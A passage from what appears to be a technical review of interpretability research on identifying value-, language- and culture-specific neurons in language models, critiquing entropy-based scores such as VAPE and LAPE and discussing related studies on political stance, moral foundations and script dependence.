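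A more complete report would give the number of neurons that pass the threshold for exactly one value, exactly two, and so on up to twelve, and repeat the count with several thresholds. Zhang, Lai and colleagues give such counts for languages. Hu and colleagues show the overlap between pairs of lists, but these overlaps don't determine the counts. For example, if half of the Justice neurons are also on the Rule of Law list and half are on the Equality list, the share that are only on the Justice list could be anywhere from none to half.

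### Political stance seems to be mostly shared across topics

All these repairs assume that the neurons worth finding are those for a single value. But a model might use the same neurons for many values, and a method that selects only exclusive neurons would then miss most of the neurons that matter. Research on political opinions is a close comparison.

Training a language model to give right-leaning answers about one topic, such as race, also shifts its answers about others, such as the economy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues investigated why in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025). For each of six topics (crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science), they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of a model. They ran both versions on the same text and measured how much each feed-forward neuron's activation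 differed between them. For each topic, they selected the 5% of neurons with the largest differences.

Neurons on all six lists made up 4.35% of the model, and the researchers called them general political neurons. The remaining 0.65% were topic-specific. So 87% of the neurons on each list were also on the other five. A neuron counted as topic-specific if it was missing from at least one list, even if it was selected for the other five topics.

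The overlap is far too large to be chance, but it may not reflect politics. The comparison used raw differences in activation, which tend to be larger for neurons with large activations. Such neurons could appear on every list because any training changes their activations a lot. Most of the selected neurons were also in the top layers, close to the output, where differences in style could show up too. Comparing two versions of the model trained on, say, opposite styles of cookery writing would show how many of the "political" neurons are selected there as well.

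Zhang, Yang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect what the model writes. They recorded activations in a right-leaning version of the model and copied them into the same neurons of the original while it answered questions. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as left-leaning or right-leaning. The original Llama-3.1-8B leaned left on all six topics. Copying the general neurons' activations moved its answers to the right on all six, while copying those of topic-specific neurons moved them mainly on that topic. The pattern was similar in three other models.

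This is better evidence for a division of labour than the lists alone, because both sets of neurons changed the answers, but in different ways. However, the general set is almost seven times as large, and the researchers did not copy activations into random neurons for comparison.

In another experiment, they did use random neurons. They trained a model to lean right on one topic while keeping the general neurons fixed, and measured how far its stance moved on the other five topics, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In Llama-3.1-8B, the average movement on the other topics was 0.63 after ordinary training, 0.42 with the general neurons fixed and 0.69 with random neurons fixed. The general neurons therefore contribute to the spread of opinions between topics, but about two thirds of it remained when they were fixed.

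Fixing more neurons did not remove the remaining movement on other topics. When the researchers widened the cut from 5% to 25%, they fixed all the original neurons and more, yet after training on crime, the movement on other topics rose from 0.43 to 0.70. They attribute this to the wider cut separating general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. Another possibility is that training changed the model's stance through attention or the neurons that were not fixed. In either case, the general neurons are not the only place where stance is shared.

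### Moral foundations are distinct but have something in common

A model may use the same neurons for several values and still tell those values apart. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for distinctions between values in hidden states instead of single neurons. The paper uses the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what moral judgments draw on: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

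For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe to separate sentences about the foundation from neutral sentences with similar wording. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state. Its weights form a direction in the space of hidden states, and the cosine of the angle between two foundations' directions measures how similar those directions are. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular.

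In OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the average cosine between the directions for different foundations was between 0.22 and 0.27, depending on the layer. We can picture each direction as a shared part plus a part of its own, with the shared part making up about a quarter of the direction's squared length. The results were similar in two other models from the same family, one with 7 billion parameters and one with a different architecture.

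Probes for six non-moral concepts, including grammatical tense, sentiment and topic, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.013, so the shared part does not appear in just any six probes. It might still reflect general emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves this open.

The size of the shared part depends on the method. In the first layer, the average cosine was 0.22 with probes and 0.41 when Reblitz-Richardson took the difference between the average hidden states for moral and neutral sentences. In another check, six non-moral probes that all used the same neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.53, so researchers measuring how much values share in a model have to choose their comparison texts carefully. VAPE uses no neutral texts, so it cannot distinguish a neuron used in all moral judgment from one that is active on all text.

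The evidence that each foundation has its own direction is weaker than the probes' near-perfect accuracy suggests. There were only 32 training pairs per foundation. Reblitz-Richardson also derived directions for the 7-billion-parameter model from an independent set of moral vignettes. The cosine between the two sets' directions for the same foundation was only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations within each set were more similar, with average cosines of about 0.4 or more. The second set had just five vignettes per foundation, so some of the mismatch is noise. But much of what these directions capture may be features of the texts rather than care or fairness.

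The directions also show where information can be read from the model, but not whether the model uses it. Reblitz-Richardson removed and amplified some of the directions and saw changes in the model's text, but did not test random directions for comparison and describes this evidence as preliminary.

### A model can separate values without a neuron for each

A direction in the hidden state can draw on thousands of neurons, none of which has to be specific to one value. For example, four neurons that are each either on or off can form 16 combinations, enough to give each of twelve values its own. The combinations can be chosen so that each neuron is on for exactly six values. All four neurons together are then enough to identify the value, but any one of them only narrows it to six.

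The entropy score would be misleading for this arrangement. Each of the four neurons has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.792, which is lower than neuron A's 1.839. The method could select all four and assign each to six values, as if the model had four neurons specific to Justice, or to whichever value has all four switched on. Deactivating one of them would disturb several values, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish between them.

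Similarities between values are another reason to expect shared neurons. A model that learned about values from human writing is unlikely to use separate neurons for neighbours on Schwartz's circle, such as Benevolence and Universalism. If the model reflects the circle, neighbours such as Security and Conformity should share neurons more often than opposites such as Security and Stimulation.

Researchers could test this by counting how many neurons each pair of Schwartz's values shares and comparing the counts with the values' distances around the circle. They would need stories that use the same settings for all ten values. Otherwise, neighbouring values may share neurons only because their stories share a vocabulary. The twelve Chinese values are less suitable because they aren't arranged in a circle.

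## What is lost by recording only whether a neuron fires?

All the scores built on firing rates, including the one by Zhang, Lai and colleagues, record only whether the neuron's gate activation was above zero on each token. An activation of 0.01 counts the same as one of 5, and any activation below zero counts as not firing.

### A neuron below zero still sends a signal

Recording only whether a neuron fires loses nothing below zero with ReLU, because ReLU turns every negative sum into zero. SiLU outputs −0.19 for a sum of −0.5, reaches its minimum of −0.28 at a sum of about −1.3, and rises back towards zero as the sum becomes more negative. These negative outputs are small, but in a gated block the second signal multiplies them. A neuron with a gate activation of −0.25 and a second signal of 4 counts as not firing, yet it subtracts its whole row of $W_2$ from the hidden state. A neuron with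 a gate activation of 0.05 and the same second signal counts as firing but adds only a fifth of its row.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that only about a quarter of gate activations in Llama-3.1-8B are positive, with layer averages between 16% and 48%. The yes-or-no count treats the rest, which are below zero, as identical.

The range below zero matters a great deal in a small group of neurons, at least for syntax, and may matter little in most others. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, picked the 1% of neurons in each layer whose sums were distributed least like a bell curve, and set only their negative sums to zero. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B then became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Doing the same to random neurons had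 little effect on grammar. The effect was also small when they did it to enough other neurons to raise perplexity equally, which in Llama took about 40% of them.

An older method also looked for neurons that become less active for a language. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) averaged each unit's output over a text and measured how well the average predicted that the text was in the target language. It kept the 1,000 best predictors and also the 1,000 worst, whose output tends to fall when the language appears. Without any prompt, the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM wrote in the intended language 12% of the time. Fixing the top units at their usual level for that language raised this to 55%, fixing the bottom units raised it to 60%, and fixing both raised it to 93%. In a small XGLM model, fixing the top units worked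 much better than fixing the bottom ones. These results are only indirect evidence about LAPE, because the method also included units outside the feed-forward neurons. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* merges the two lists by using a correlation ratio, which is high whether a neuron's activation rises or falls.

### Two neurons that the entropy score misses

Suppose a neuron's activation is around 2 on every token of the Justice stories and around 0.5 on every token of the stories about the other eleven values. Its activations clearly distinguish the Justice stories from the rest. But the neuron fires on 100% of tokens under all twelve values, so its entropy is ln 12, the maximum, and the score ranks it as completely unspecific.

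Now suppose a neuron's activation is around −0.2 on Justice stories and around 0.5 on the rest. Its firing rate is 0% for Justice and 100% for the other eleven values, which gives an entropy of ln 11, or 2.398. The gap lowers the entropy, but the neuron still ranks far behind neuron A from the earlier examples, which scored 1.839. If it were selected anyway, the activity floor would assign it to every value except Justice.

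A third kind of neuron stays below zero throughout, at a different level for one category. It never fires, so the floor removes it.

### Comparing whole distributions

The method in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, called DLN for short, keeps the full distribution of a neuron's gate activations for each language. It compares two languages $k$ and $k'$ by their overlap coefficient:

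$$S_{k,k'} = \int \min\big(p_k(a),\,p_{k'}(a)\big)\,da$$

Here $p_k(a)$ is the density of activation $a$ on text in language $k$. The coefficient is the area that lies under both curves. It is 1 if the curves are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

For a rough example, sort a neuron's activations into three ranges.

| Category | Below 0 | 0 to 1 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 25% | 15% | 60% |
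| Harmony | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Smaller of the two | 25% | 15% | 10% |

The firing rate is 75% for both values, so the entropy score does not distinguish them. Across the three ranges, the overlap is 25 + 15 + 10 = 50%. The researchers used 400 ranges per neuron instead of three, and any number from 50 to 800 selected almost the same neurons.

The next step splits the languages into two groups, $A$ and the rest. Seven languages allow 63 such splits. For each one, the method finds the pair of languages on opposite sides that overlap the most, and it chooses the split where this largest overlap is smallest. It selects the neuron if

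$$\min_{A}\;\max_{k\in A,\;k'\notin A} S_{k,k'} \;\le\; \tau$$

The smaller group then becomes the neuron's label. Suppose Chinese and Japanese overlap by 0.7 with each other and by at most 0.3 with any other language. Splitting off Chinese alone would make the largest overlap between the two groups 0.7, so the method keeps Chinese and Japanese together and labels the neuron Chinese-Japanese.

The threshold $\tau$ is again a percentile, set at the lowest 1% of overlaps, so this method also returns neurons in any model. But its value is easier to interpret than an entropy. In Llama-3.1-8B, $\tau$ was 0.40, which is the overlap between two bell curves of equal width whose centres are about 1.7 standard deviations apart. This threshold selected 2,972 neurons for single languages and 654 for two or three languages.

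Using activation strength isn't enough by itself. Tang and colleagues had already tried computing entropy from average activations, which did worse than using firing rates. When the DLN researchers replaced the overlap with distances that grow with the gap between the distributions, the method favoured neurons with widely varying activations, and selectivity fell. Measuring whether the distributions are separate, regardless of how far apart they are, did help.

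### The damage depends on how researchers intervene

The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B with the seven languages Tang and colleagues used. They selected neurons using 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per language. To test a language's neurons, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average on the other languages instead of deactivating it. They measured damage as the rise in loss, in nats per token, on separate Wikipedia text and on FLORES, a collection of translated sentences. A rise of one nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

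In Llama-3.1-8B, tested on Wikipedia text, intervening on DLN's single-language neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as intervening on LAPE's, and 3.1 times as much as intervening on the language-specific neurons of Zhang, Lai and colleagues. The researchers also ran the comparison with LAPE's usual intervention, which sets activations to zero.

| Target language | Neurons: LAPE | Neurons: DLN | Set to zero: LAPE | Set to zero: DLN | Replaced by average: LAPE | Replaced by average: DLN |
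|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.332 | 0.009 |
| French | 822 | 780 | 0.121 | 0.297 | 0.141 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.075 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 0.406 | 0.881 | 0.918 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 0.239 | 0.419 | 0.336 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 1.724 | 0.834 | 2.169 | 1.596 |

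When activations are set to zero, DLN's lead over LAPE per neuron falls from 4.9 to about 2.4. DLN then does slightly less damage per language on average, 0.37 nats against 0.41, though it used about a third fewer neurons. So roughly half of DLN's reported advantage per neuron depends on an intervention that suits it.

Abandoning the yes-or-no count explains less of the rest of DLN's lead than the comparison with LAPE suggests. When the researchers cut all the lists to the same length, DLN's selectivity (damage to the target languages divided by damage to the others) in Llama-3.1-8B was four to eight times LAPE's, but only 1.1 to 1.9 times that of Zhang, Lai and colleagues' method, whose score, like LAPE's, uses firing rates. In SmolLM3-3B, DLN's selectivity was 2.6 to 3.5 times that of their method.

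Neurons on the same list also differ in how much they affect the target language. DLN and LAPE agreed on 989 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing these raised the target language's loss by 0.27 nats on average and hardly affected other languages. Replacing the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE selected raised the target language's loss by only 0.10 nats.

Replacing the DLN neurons also lowered Llama's accuracy on tasks in the target language, by 4.9 percentage points on a reading test and 9.4 on school mathematics, compared with 2.8 and 7.0 for LAPE. Accuracy in other languages barely changed with either method.

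### Neurons that go quiet on English

The strangest row of the table is English, whose 188 neurons have an average activation of 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. The average on English is negative for 70% of the English neurons in Llama, 72% in SmolLM3-3B and 63% in Qwen3-4B. Setting such neurons to zero during English text changes little, because they are already near zero. Replacing their activations with their average on other languages moves them about 1.6 standard deviations and makes the model's English much worse.

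One could equally call them neurons for everything except English. They are labelled English because the rule names a neuron after the smaller group, and LAPE's floor would tend to give the opposite label. Setting the neurons to zero hardly harmed English, so the model doesn't need their activity to process it. Replacing their activations switches on a signal that is normally absent from English text, so the resulting damage shows that the signal has influence, not that the model needs it.

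A test of switching the output language fits this reading. To switch the output from English to another language, the researchers set English neurons to their average on other languages and the new language's neurons to their usual level for that language. The model switched to the intended language 75% of the time when they used the English neurons with a negative average, 15% with the positive ones, and 1% with LAPE's. Switching into English succeeded 71% of the time with the negative neurons and at least 96% with the positive ones and with LAPE's.

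Negative averages don't fully explain why replacing the Spanish neurons' values did eleven times as much damage as setting them to zero. Only 2% of these neurons have a negative average, and their overall average on other languages is −0.01, so the two interventions should have similar effects. The cause could be the dozen or so of the 616 neurons that are strongly active on every language but Spanish. If so, a large part of the Spanish result depends on very few neurons. The researchers could check this by replacing only those.

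### Chinese and Japanese share most of their neurons

DLN found only 27 neurons for Chinese alone, and replacing them had almost no effect. It associated 93% of its Chinese neurons with other languages as well, most often just Japanese. Replacing the 232 neurons shared by only Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. Like Tang and colleagues, the researchers attribute this pairing to the written characters the two languages share.

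For the four most common groups of languages, DLN selected 465 neurons, while the method of Zhang, Lai and colleagues selected 1,329. The DLN neurons did about seven times as much damage per neuron to the languages in the group. But the neurons shared by French and Spanish had little effect compared with those for each language alone.

### Moving random neurons equally far

DLN selects neurons whose activations differ between languages, and the intervention moves them by that difference. Moving any neurons that far might do as much damage. To check, the researchers drew random neurons from the same layers, in the same numbers, and moved each one by as many of its own standard deviations as the matched DLN neuron (between 1.6 and 2.2).

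Moving the random neurons raised the target language's loss by an average of 0.013 nats, compared with 1.198 for the DLN neurons. It also raised the loss on other languages by 0.013 nats, compared with 0.006 for the DLN neurons. Moving the random neurons half as far halved the effect.

This makes it very unlikely that the size of the move alone explains the damage, but it doesn't rule out every difference between the two sets. A neuron with a small standard deviation moves less in absolute terms, and the random neurons may have had smaller standard deviations or rows in $W_2$ with less influence. Matching the absolute change in the hidden state would be a stricter control.

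### The gate and the product

The yes-or-no count also ignores the second signal, whose sign helps determine whether a gated block adds or subtracts the neuron's row. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that strong outputs of a gated neuron fall into two groups. The gate is positive in both, but the product is positive in one and negative in the other. LAPE would count a neuron in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) as firing both on code with comparison and minus signs, where its product was 2.76, and on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817", where its product was −4.53.

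*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units. Several of the units that best distinguished Arabic were negative sides.

The simplest repair, computing the entropy from the sign of the product, fails because about half of all products are positive in every layer and every language in both models, so the firing rates no longer differ much between languages. When the DLN researchers selected neurons by their products but still intervened at the gate, selectivity in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE, from 126 to 13 for the method of Zhang, Lai and colleagues, and from 274 to 194 for DLN. Intervening at the product as well lowered all three further, to 3.9, 9.9 and 97.

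The figure of one half is an average over neurons, and a single neuron can be far from it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) points out a symmetry that helps explain the average. If we reverse the signs of a neuron's weights in $W_3$ and of its row in $W_2$, the changes cancel and the model behaves exactly as before. Training should therefore produce neurons with mostly positive products about as often as neurons with mostly negative ones. The measured drop in selectivity is better evidence against using entropy here than the average, which doesn't by itself prove that entropy is useless.

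### Which of this holds for values?

The DLN results are all about languages, but Hu and colleagues use the same above-zero test and formula, so the arithmetic of the two Justice examples holds for VAPE in any model. VAPE uses only the gate activation, so it also cannot distinguish a neuron that adds its row for Justice from one that subtracts it.

The arithmetic doesn't establish how many such neurons exist for values, or whether they affect a model's choices. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from news about world affairs, sport, business and technology. In the most active units of a Llama model, each topic tended to occupy its own range of activation strengths, with limited overlap. However, these units were entries of the hidden state, and news topics differ in vocabulary far more than C-Voice stories do.

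Shared vocabulary is a serious obstacle for DLN too. Suppose that a share $w$ of the tokens in each value's stories concerns the value, and that a neuron's activations on all the other tokens follow the same distribution under every value. The curves for any two values then have at least those other tokens in common, so

$$S_{k,k'} \ge 1-w$$

If a tenth of the tokens concern the value, the overlap cannot fall below 0.90. To reach the 0.40 threshold used in Llama, the neuron would have to behave differently on at least 60% of tokens. A percentile threshold would hide this problem because it would rise until some neurons passed.

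Averaging each neuron's activation over a whole story, as Kojima and colleagues did over a text, would make values easier to tell apart. If a neuron's mean activation per token differs between Justice and Harmony by 0.1 standard deviations, and both distributions are bell curves, they overlap by 0.96. Averages over 200 independent tokens would differ by 1.4 standard deviations, and their distributions would overlap by 0.48. The gain would be smaller in practice because tokens in a story depend on each other. Averaging would also sharpen differences in topic as much as differences in value.

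DLN's method of splitting categories may also suit values less well than languages. It requires the activation distributions of any two categories on opposite sides of the split to be well separated. If a neuron's activation changes gradually around Schwartz's circle, any split puts at least two pairs of neighbouring values, such as Security and Conformity, on opposite sides even though their distributions overlap heavily. DLN would then reject the neuron despite the large amount of information it carries about values.

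Researchers would therefore have to measure on value-labelled text how far the distributions separate, whether any value resembles English in the negative range, and whether Justice and Rule of Law pair up as Chinese and Japanese do. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, developed a way to tell such findings from noise for neurons that respond to elements of the Python programming language. Wilam generates two sets of prompts from the same written specification and uses the disagreement between them as the unit of noise. He then shuffles the labels and interprets the neurons only if the real result exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. To apply this to values, researchers would need a second, independently written set of stories for each of the twelve values, and the overlap between Justice and Harmony would have to be clearly lower than the overlap between the two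 sets for Justice.

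## Do the selected neurons respond to the value, or to the words, topic and language of the text?

A story about Patriotism and a story about Integrity can differ in words and topic as well as in value. The Patriotism story may mention a border or a national holiday, and the Integrity story a till or a tax form. VAPE uses only firing counts and labels, so if money comes up mostly in the Integrity stories, a neuron that fires on talk of money gets a low entropy. The method could then list that neuron under Integrity, even though it would fire just as often on a bank statement.

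### Two topics per value are too few

In C-Voice, the collection used for the twelve Chinese values, each value has just two conflict topics. We can write a neuron's firing rate on topic $c$ of value $v$ as

$$p_{vc} = m + a_v + b_{vc}$$

where $m$ is the neuron's overall rate, $a_v$ is what the value adds and $b_{vc}$ is what the topic adds. The rate for the value is then $m + a_v$ plus the average of its two topic effects. The entropy score uses only this total, so it cannot distinguish a value effect from a topic effect.

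Each value has two topics, and any difference between them must come from the topic, since the value is the same. If the twelve values differ from each other much more than the two topics within a value do, topic alone is unlikely to explain the differences between values. A nested analysis of variance can test this. With two topics per value, the standard deviation of the value effects would have to be about 0.93 times that of the topic effects for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level half the time. That ratio falls to 0.42 with six topics per value and about 0.3 with ten.

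These numbers are for a single neuron, and a search through hundreds of thousands of neurons needs a much stricter significance level. The test also assumes that topic effects are unrelated to the value. If both Patriotism topics involve the nation, the test counts a response to country names as a value effect. Adding more topics that involve the nation would not fix that.

### Subtracting language neurons from culture neurons

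Another approach is to find the neurons that respond to the unwanted difference and remove them from the list. Namazifard and Galke (2025) tried this in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* to find neurons that respond to, say, Danish culture but not to the Danish language.

They first ran LAPE on Wikipedia, with 100 million tokens in each of six languages: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They then computed the same entropy across six cultures and called it culture activation probability entropy (CAPE). For this they built MUREL, a collection of 85.2 million tokens from 69 existing datasets. It contains proverbs, idioms, etiquette rules, poems, dialect and survey answers that they rewrote as statements, such as the German for "Family is important in my life". They used 10 million tokens per culture to select neurons. Both searches kept the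 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. The last step was a subtraction:

$$P_m = C_m \setminus L_k$$

$C_m$ is the set of neurons selected for culture $m$, and $L_k$ is the set selected for its language. $P_m$ is the set of neurons in $C_m$ but not in $L_k$, which Namazifard and Galke call pure culture neurons.

The 1% cut gave 3,523 neurons in Llama-2-7B, 4,588 in Llama-3.1-8B, 1,004 in Qwen2.5-7B and 7,373 in Gemma-3-12B. The Qwen figure is suspiciously low because it implies that only 3,584 neurons per layer were searched. That is the length of the model's hidden state, and its feed-forward blocks are about five times as wide, so the search may have missed most of the neurons.

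On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure. Most of the selected neurons were in the upper layers. No pure neuron belonged to all six cultures, which Namazifard and Galke take as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But a search for low entropy would hardly ever select a neuron that fires equally often for all six.

They tested the neurons by deactivating them and measuring perplexity on 100,000 further tokens of MUREL per culture. Perplexity rose mainly on the target culture, and deactivating the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, deactivating only the pure neurons produced about 76% of the rise from deactivating all the culture neurons.

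### What subtraction can and cannot remove

The weakness of this design is that each culture is paired with one language. The Danish culture texts are in Danish and the Persian ones are in Persian, so the six culture labels divide the texts exactly as six language labels would. CAPE is therefore LAPE applied to different texts, and a pure culture neuron is one that the method selects on MUREL but not on Wikipedia. The selection could differ because of culture, or because Wikipedia is an encyclopedia and MUREL is a mixture of proverbs, poems and survey answers.

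Two lists of neurons from different texts rarely match exactly. Zhang, Lai and colleagues' lists of language-specific neurons overlapped by only 80.7%, even though both came from mathematics problems. To get a baseline for culture, researchers could run LAPE on news articles in the six languages and subtract the Wikipedia neurons. If about 57% of the news neurons also remained, the share of pure culture neurons would not be evidence of anything specific to culture.

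The deactivation test does not settle this, because it measured damage only on MUREL. A better test would measure damage on Danish Wikipedia and on English texts about Danish customs. Deactivating neurons for Danish culture should do more damage on the English texts, while deactivating leftover language neurons should do more on Danish Wikipedia.

Even with better texts, subtraction is crude. It removes a neuron just above the threshold for language neurons and keeps one just below it, although the two respond to language almost equally. It also removes any neuron that responds to both language and culture, so if a model handles Danish culture partly through its Danish language neurons, the method discards some of the neurons it is meant to find. Subtraction can also only remove influences for which researchers have separate labelled texts.

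Within a single run of VAPE, the texts for all twelve values are in the same language, so language alone cannot lower a neuron's entropy. Topic can still lower it. To control for this, researchers could write plain stories on each of the 24 topics, without any dilemma, and exclude the neurons that those stories select. But a neuron that responds to the value of patriotism may also fire on a plain story about a national holiday, and it would then be excluded.

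### Language neurons depend heavily on the script

C-Voice is in both Chinese and English, which allows another check. A neuron that responds to justice should be on the Justice list in both languages. If the lists for LLaMA-3-8B contain about 573 neurons for English and 765 for Chinese, and both come from the same 5% of active neurons, about 19 neurons would be on both lists by chance. An overlap far above that would show that the selection does not depend entirely on the words of one language. The neurons could still be responding to topic, since the stories cover the same topics in both languages.

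Research on language neurons suggests that such lists may change when the form of the text changes. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested whether these neurons respond to a language or to its script. They took matching sentences in eleven languages and used software to rewrite those in non-Latin scripts, such as the Hindi and Russian ones, in Latin letters, without changing the words or their order. They ran LAPE separately on the original and rewritten texts, with the usual 1% entropy cut and a floor at the 95th percentile.

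Verma and colleagues compared the original and rewritten lists for each language by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity was typically below 0.3. Two equally long lists with a similarity of 0.3 share 46% of their neurons, so the paper's description of the lists as almost disjoint is too strong for the higher scores. The list for a rewritten language had close to zero similarity with the list for English, so the model did not simply treat Hindi in Latin letters as English.

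Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the lists much less. For several languages with distinctive scripts, including Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the similarity between the lists from normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7, which means that two equally long lists share over 80% of their neurons. The main results come from Llama-3.2-1B, and three other models with up to 9 billion parameters showed the same contrast. The larger models could translate the rewritten text fairly well, so failure to understand it does not explain why the lists differ.

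The change of script may not explain the whole difference either, because the researchers rewrote all the non-Latin languages at once, which changed what each language was compared with. A neuron that fires on any Latin text separates English and Spanish from the rest in the original collection, but no longer does so once every language is in Latin letters. Some neurons were on the English list only in the original run, even though the English sentences stayed the same. Rewriting one language at a time would isolate the effect of script.

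Verma and colleagues also changed the neurons' activations while the model processed Hindi. The table shows the resulting perplexity divided by the intact model's perplexity, so 1 means perplexity did not change.

| Hindi neurons | Change | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected on both normal and shuffled text | Set to zero | 2.79 | 4.35 |
| Selected only on normal text | Set to zero | 1.08 | 0.86 |
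| Selected in both scripts | Replaced by English average | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Selected only in the Hindi script | Replaced by English average | 0.31 | 7.74 |

Random neurons gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.06. The ratio fell to 0.31 because the smaller model often switched to English, which it predicts with more confidence, not because it became better at Hindi.

The paper concludes that the neurons most important for producing text are those that stay on the list when the text's surface form changes. The first two rows support this for word order, but the last two contradict it for script, because the neurons tied to the Hindi script had by far the larger effect. A neuron that stays on the list is a better candidate for representing something abstract, but it is not necessarily important for producing text.

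The shuffling test would be easy to repeat on C-Voice. Shuffling a story keeps its words but removes the information about who did what to whom. If most of the Integrity neurons were still selected after shuffling, their selection would not depend on the model understanding the dilemma. They might still respond to the value, because words like "wallet", "owner" and "returned" suggest honesty to a human reader even when shuffled. But the researchers could no longer use the lists of selected neurons as evidence that these neurons do more than track vocabulary.

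### Moral judgments share neurons with other judgments

Researchers can also change the judgment while keeping almost all of the wording. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) does this with 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. It measures how a model's internal activity and answer change between two versions of a short phrase, and does not use the entropy score.

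One pair is "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". The two versions in each pair differ in one to three tokens, and one version is better by some standard. That standard is moral in 80 pairs. In another 107, it is prudence (a person's own interests), etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. One of the evidence pairs contrasts verifying a surprising statistic before citing it with trusting it. The remaining 40 pairs describe a thing, such as a harvest after steady rain or after a drought, rather than someone's conduct.

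Five people rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers kept 227 of 242. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

Liga and colleagues had the models complete each phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is". They added up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving ones. They measured a model's preference for the better version of a phrase as that version's score minus the other's.

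Most of the study concerns attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. In each model, the researchers found ten heads that affected moral answers. These heads accounted for about the same share of the effect on answers about other norms, whether or not the prompt contained "morally".

Similarly, some neurons shifted consistently when a phrase changed from acceptable to unacceptable, for all kinds of norm. In the late layers of every model, the neurons' average shifts on moral pairs correlated with their average shifts on pairs about other norms, with coefficients between 0.70 and 0.94.

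Other neurons did distinguish moral pairs from the rest, tens of thousands per model by a simple count. But such a count also picks up differences in topic. Even among moral pairs, those about care differed from the others in 13 to 1,900 neurons, depending on the model.

Liga and colleagues tested whether the distinguishing neurons affect the answer. They used half of the pairs to choose the 25 neurons in each layer that best separated moral pairs from pairs about other norms, then replaced these neurons' activations with their averages and tested the model on the other half. In four models, all from the Llama family, this weakened moral preferences and left other preferences almost unchanged, but only when the prompt did not contain "morally".

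| Model | Moral pairs | Other norms | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −9% | −1% | +2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −8% | −2% | +3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5% | 0% | +1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −9% | +1% | +1% |

The other ten models showed no such specific effect. A drop of 5% to 9% is small, but it appeared on pairs the researchers had not used to select neurons, so it is better evidence than the count.

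### The same danger to a child or to oneself

The neurons in these four models might respond to morality, or to the situations that moral phrases tend to describe. To test which, Liga and colleagues wrote 23 sets of twins. Each set has a moral and a prudential pair that share a scenario and differ only in who bears the consequences. In one set, a driver sets off without fastening a seatbelt, which is their child's in the moral pair and their own in the prudential pair.

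Replacing the activations of the same neurons weakened the model's preference about equally for both twins. The preference fell more for the moral twin only in the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, by one to two percentage points. The neurons therefore seem to respond mostly to the situation, regardless of who is in danger.

A classifier trained on the models' hidden states for the main pairs still picked out the moral twin in 90% of the sets. So a model can represent that a matter is moral without depending much on the neurons that best separate moral texts from others. The exact figures need confirmation, because the test was small and language models checked the twins instead of the human raters.

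The edited words do not fully explain the chosen neurons' effect on moral preferences either. Liga and colleagues also tested 73 pairs that differed only in a word that is neither good nor bad in itself, such as "with" or "without", and the neurons still affected moral preferences in two of the Llama models.

### Some moral features were detectors of the word "morally"

A single word can easily mislead a search, as happened with the study's sparse autoencoders. Liga and colleagues selected features that responded more strongly to moral prompts, which ended in "is morally", than to neutral ones, which ended in phrases such as "is typically". When the researchers added "is morally" to descriptions of things, the features reached 70% to 99% of the activation they had shown on moral phrases. When they removed "morally" from the moral phrases, activation fell to between 1% and 33% of its earlier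 level. In most of the autoencoders, replacing "morally" with "socially" produced about half the activation, and replacing it with "logically" produced about a third.

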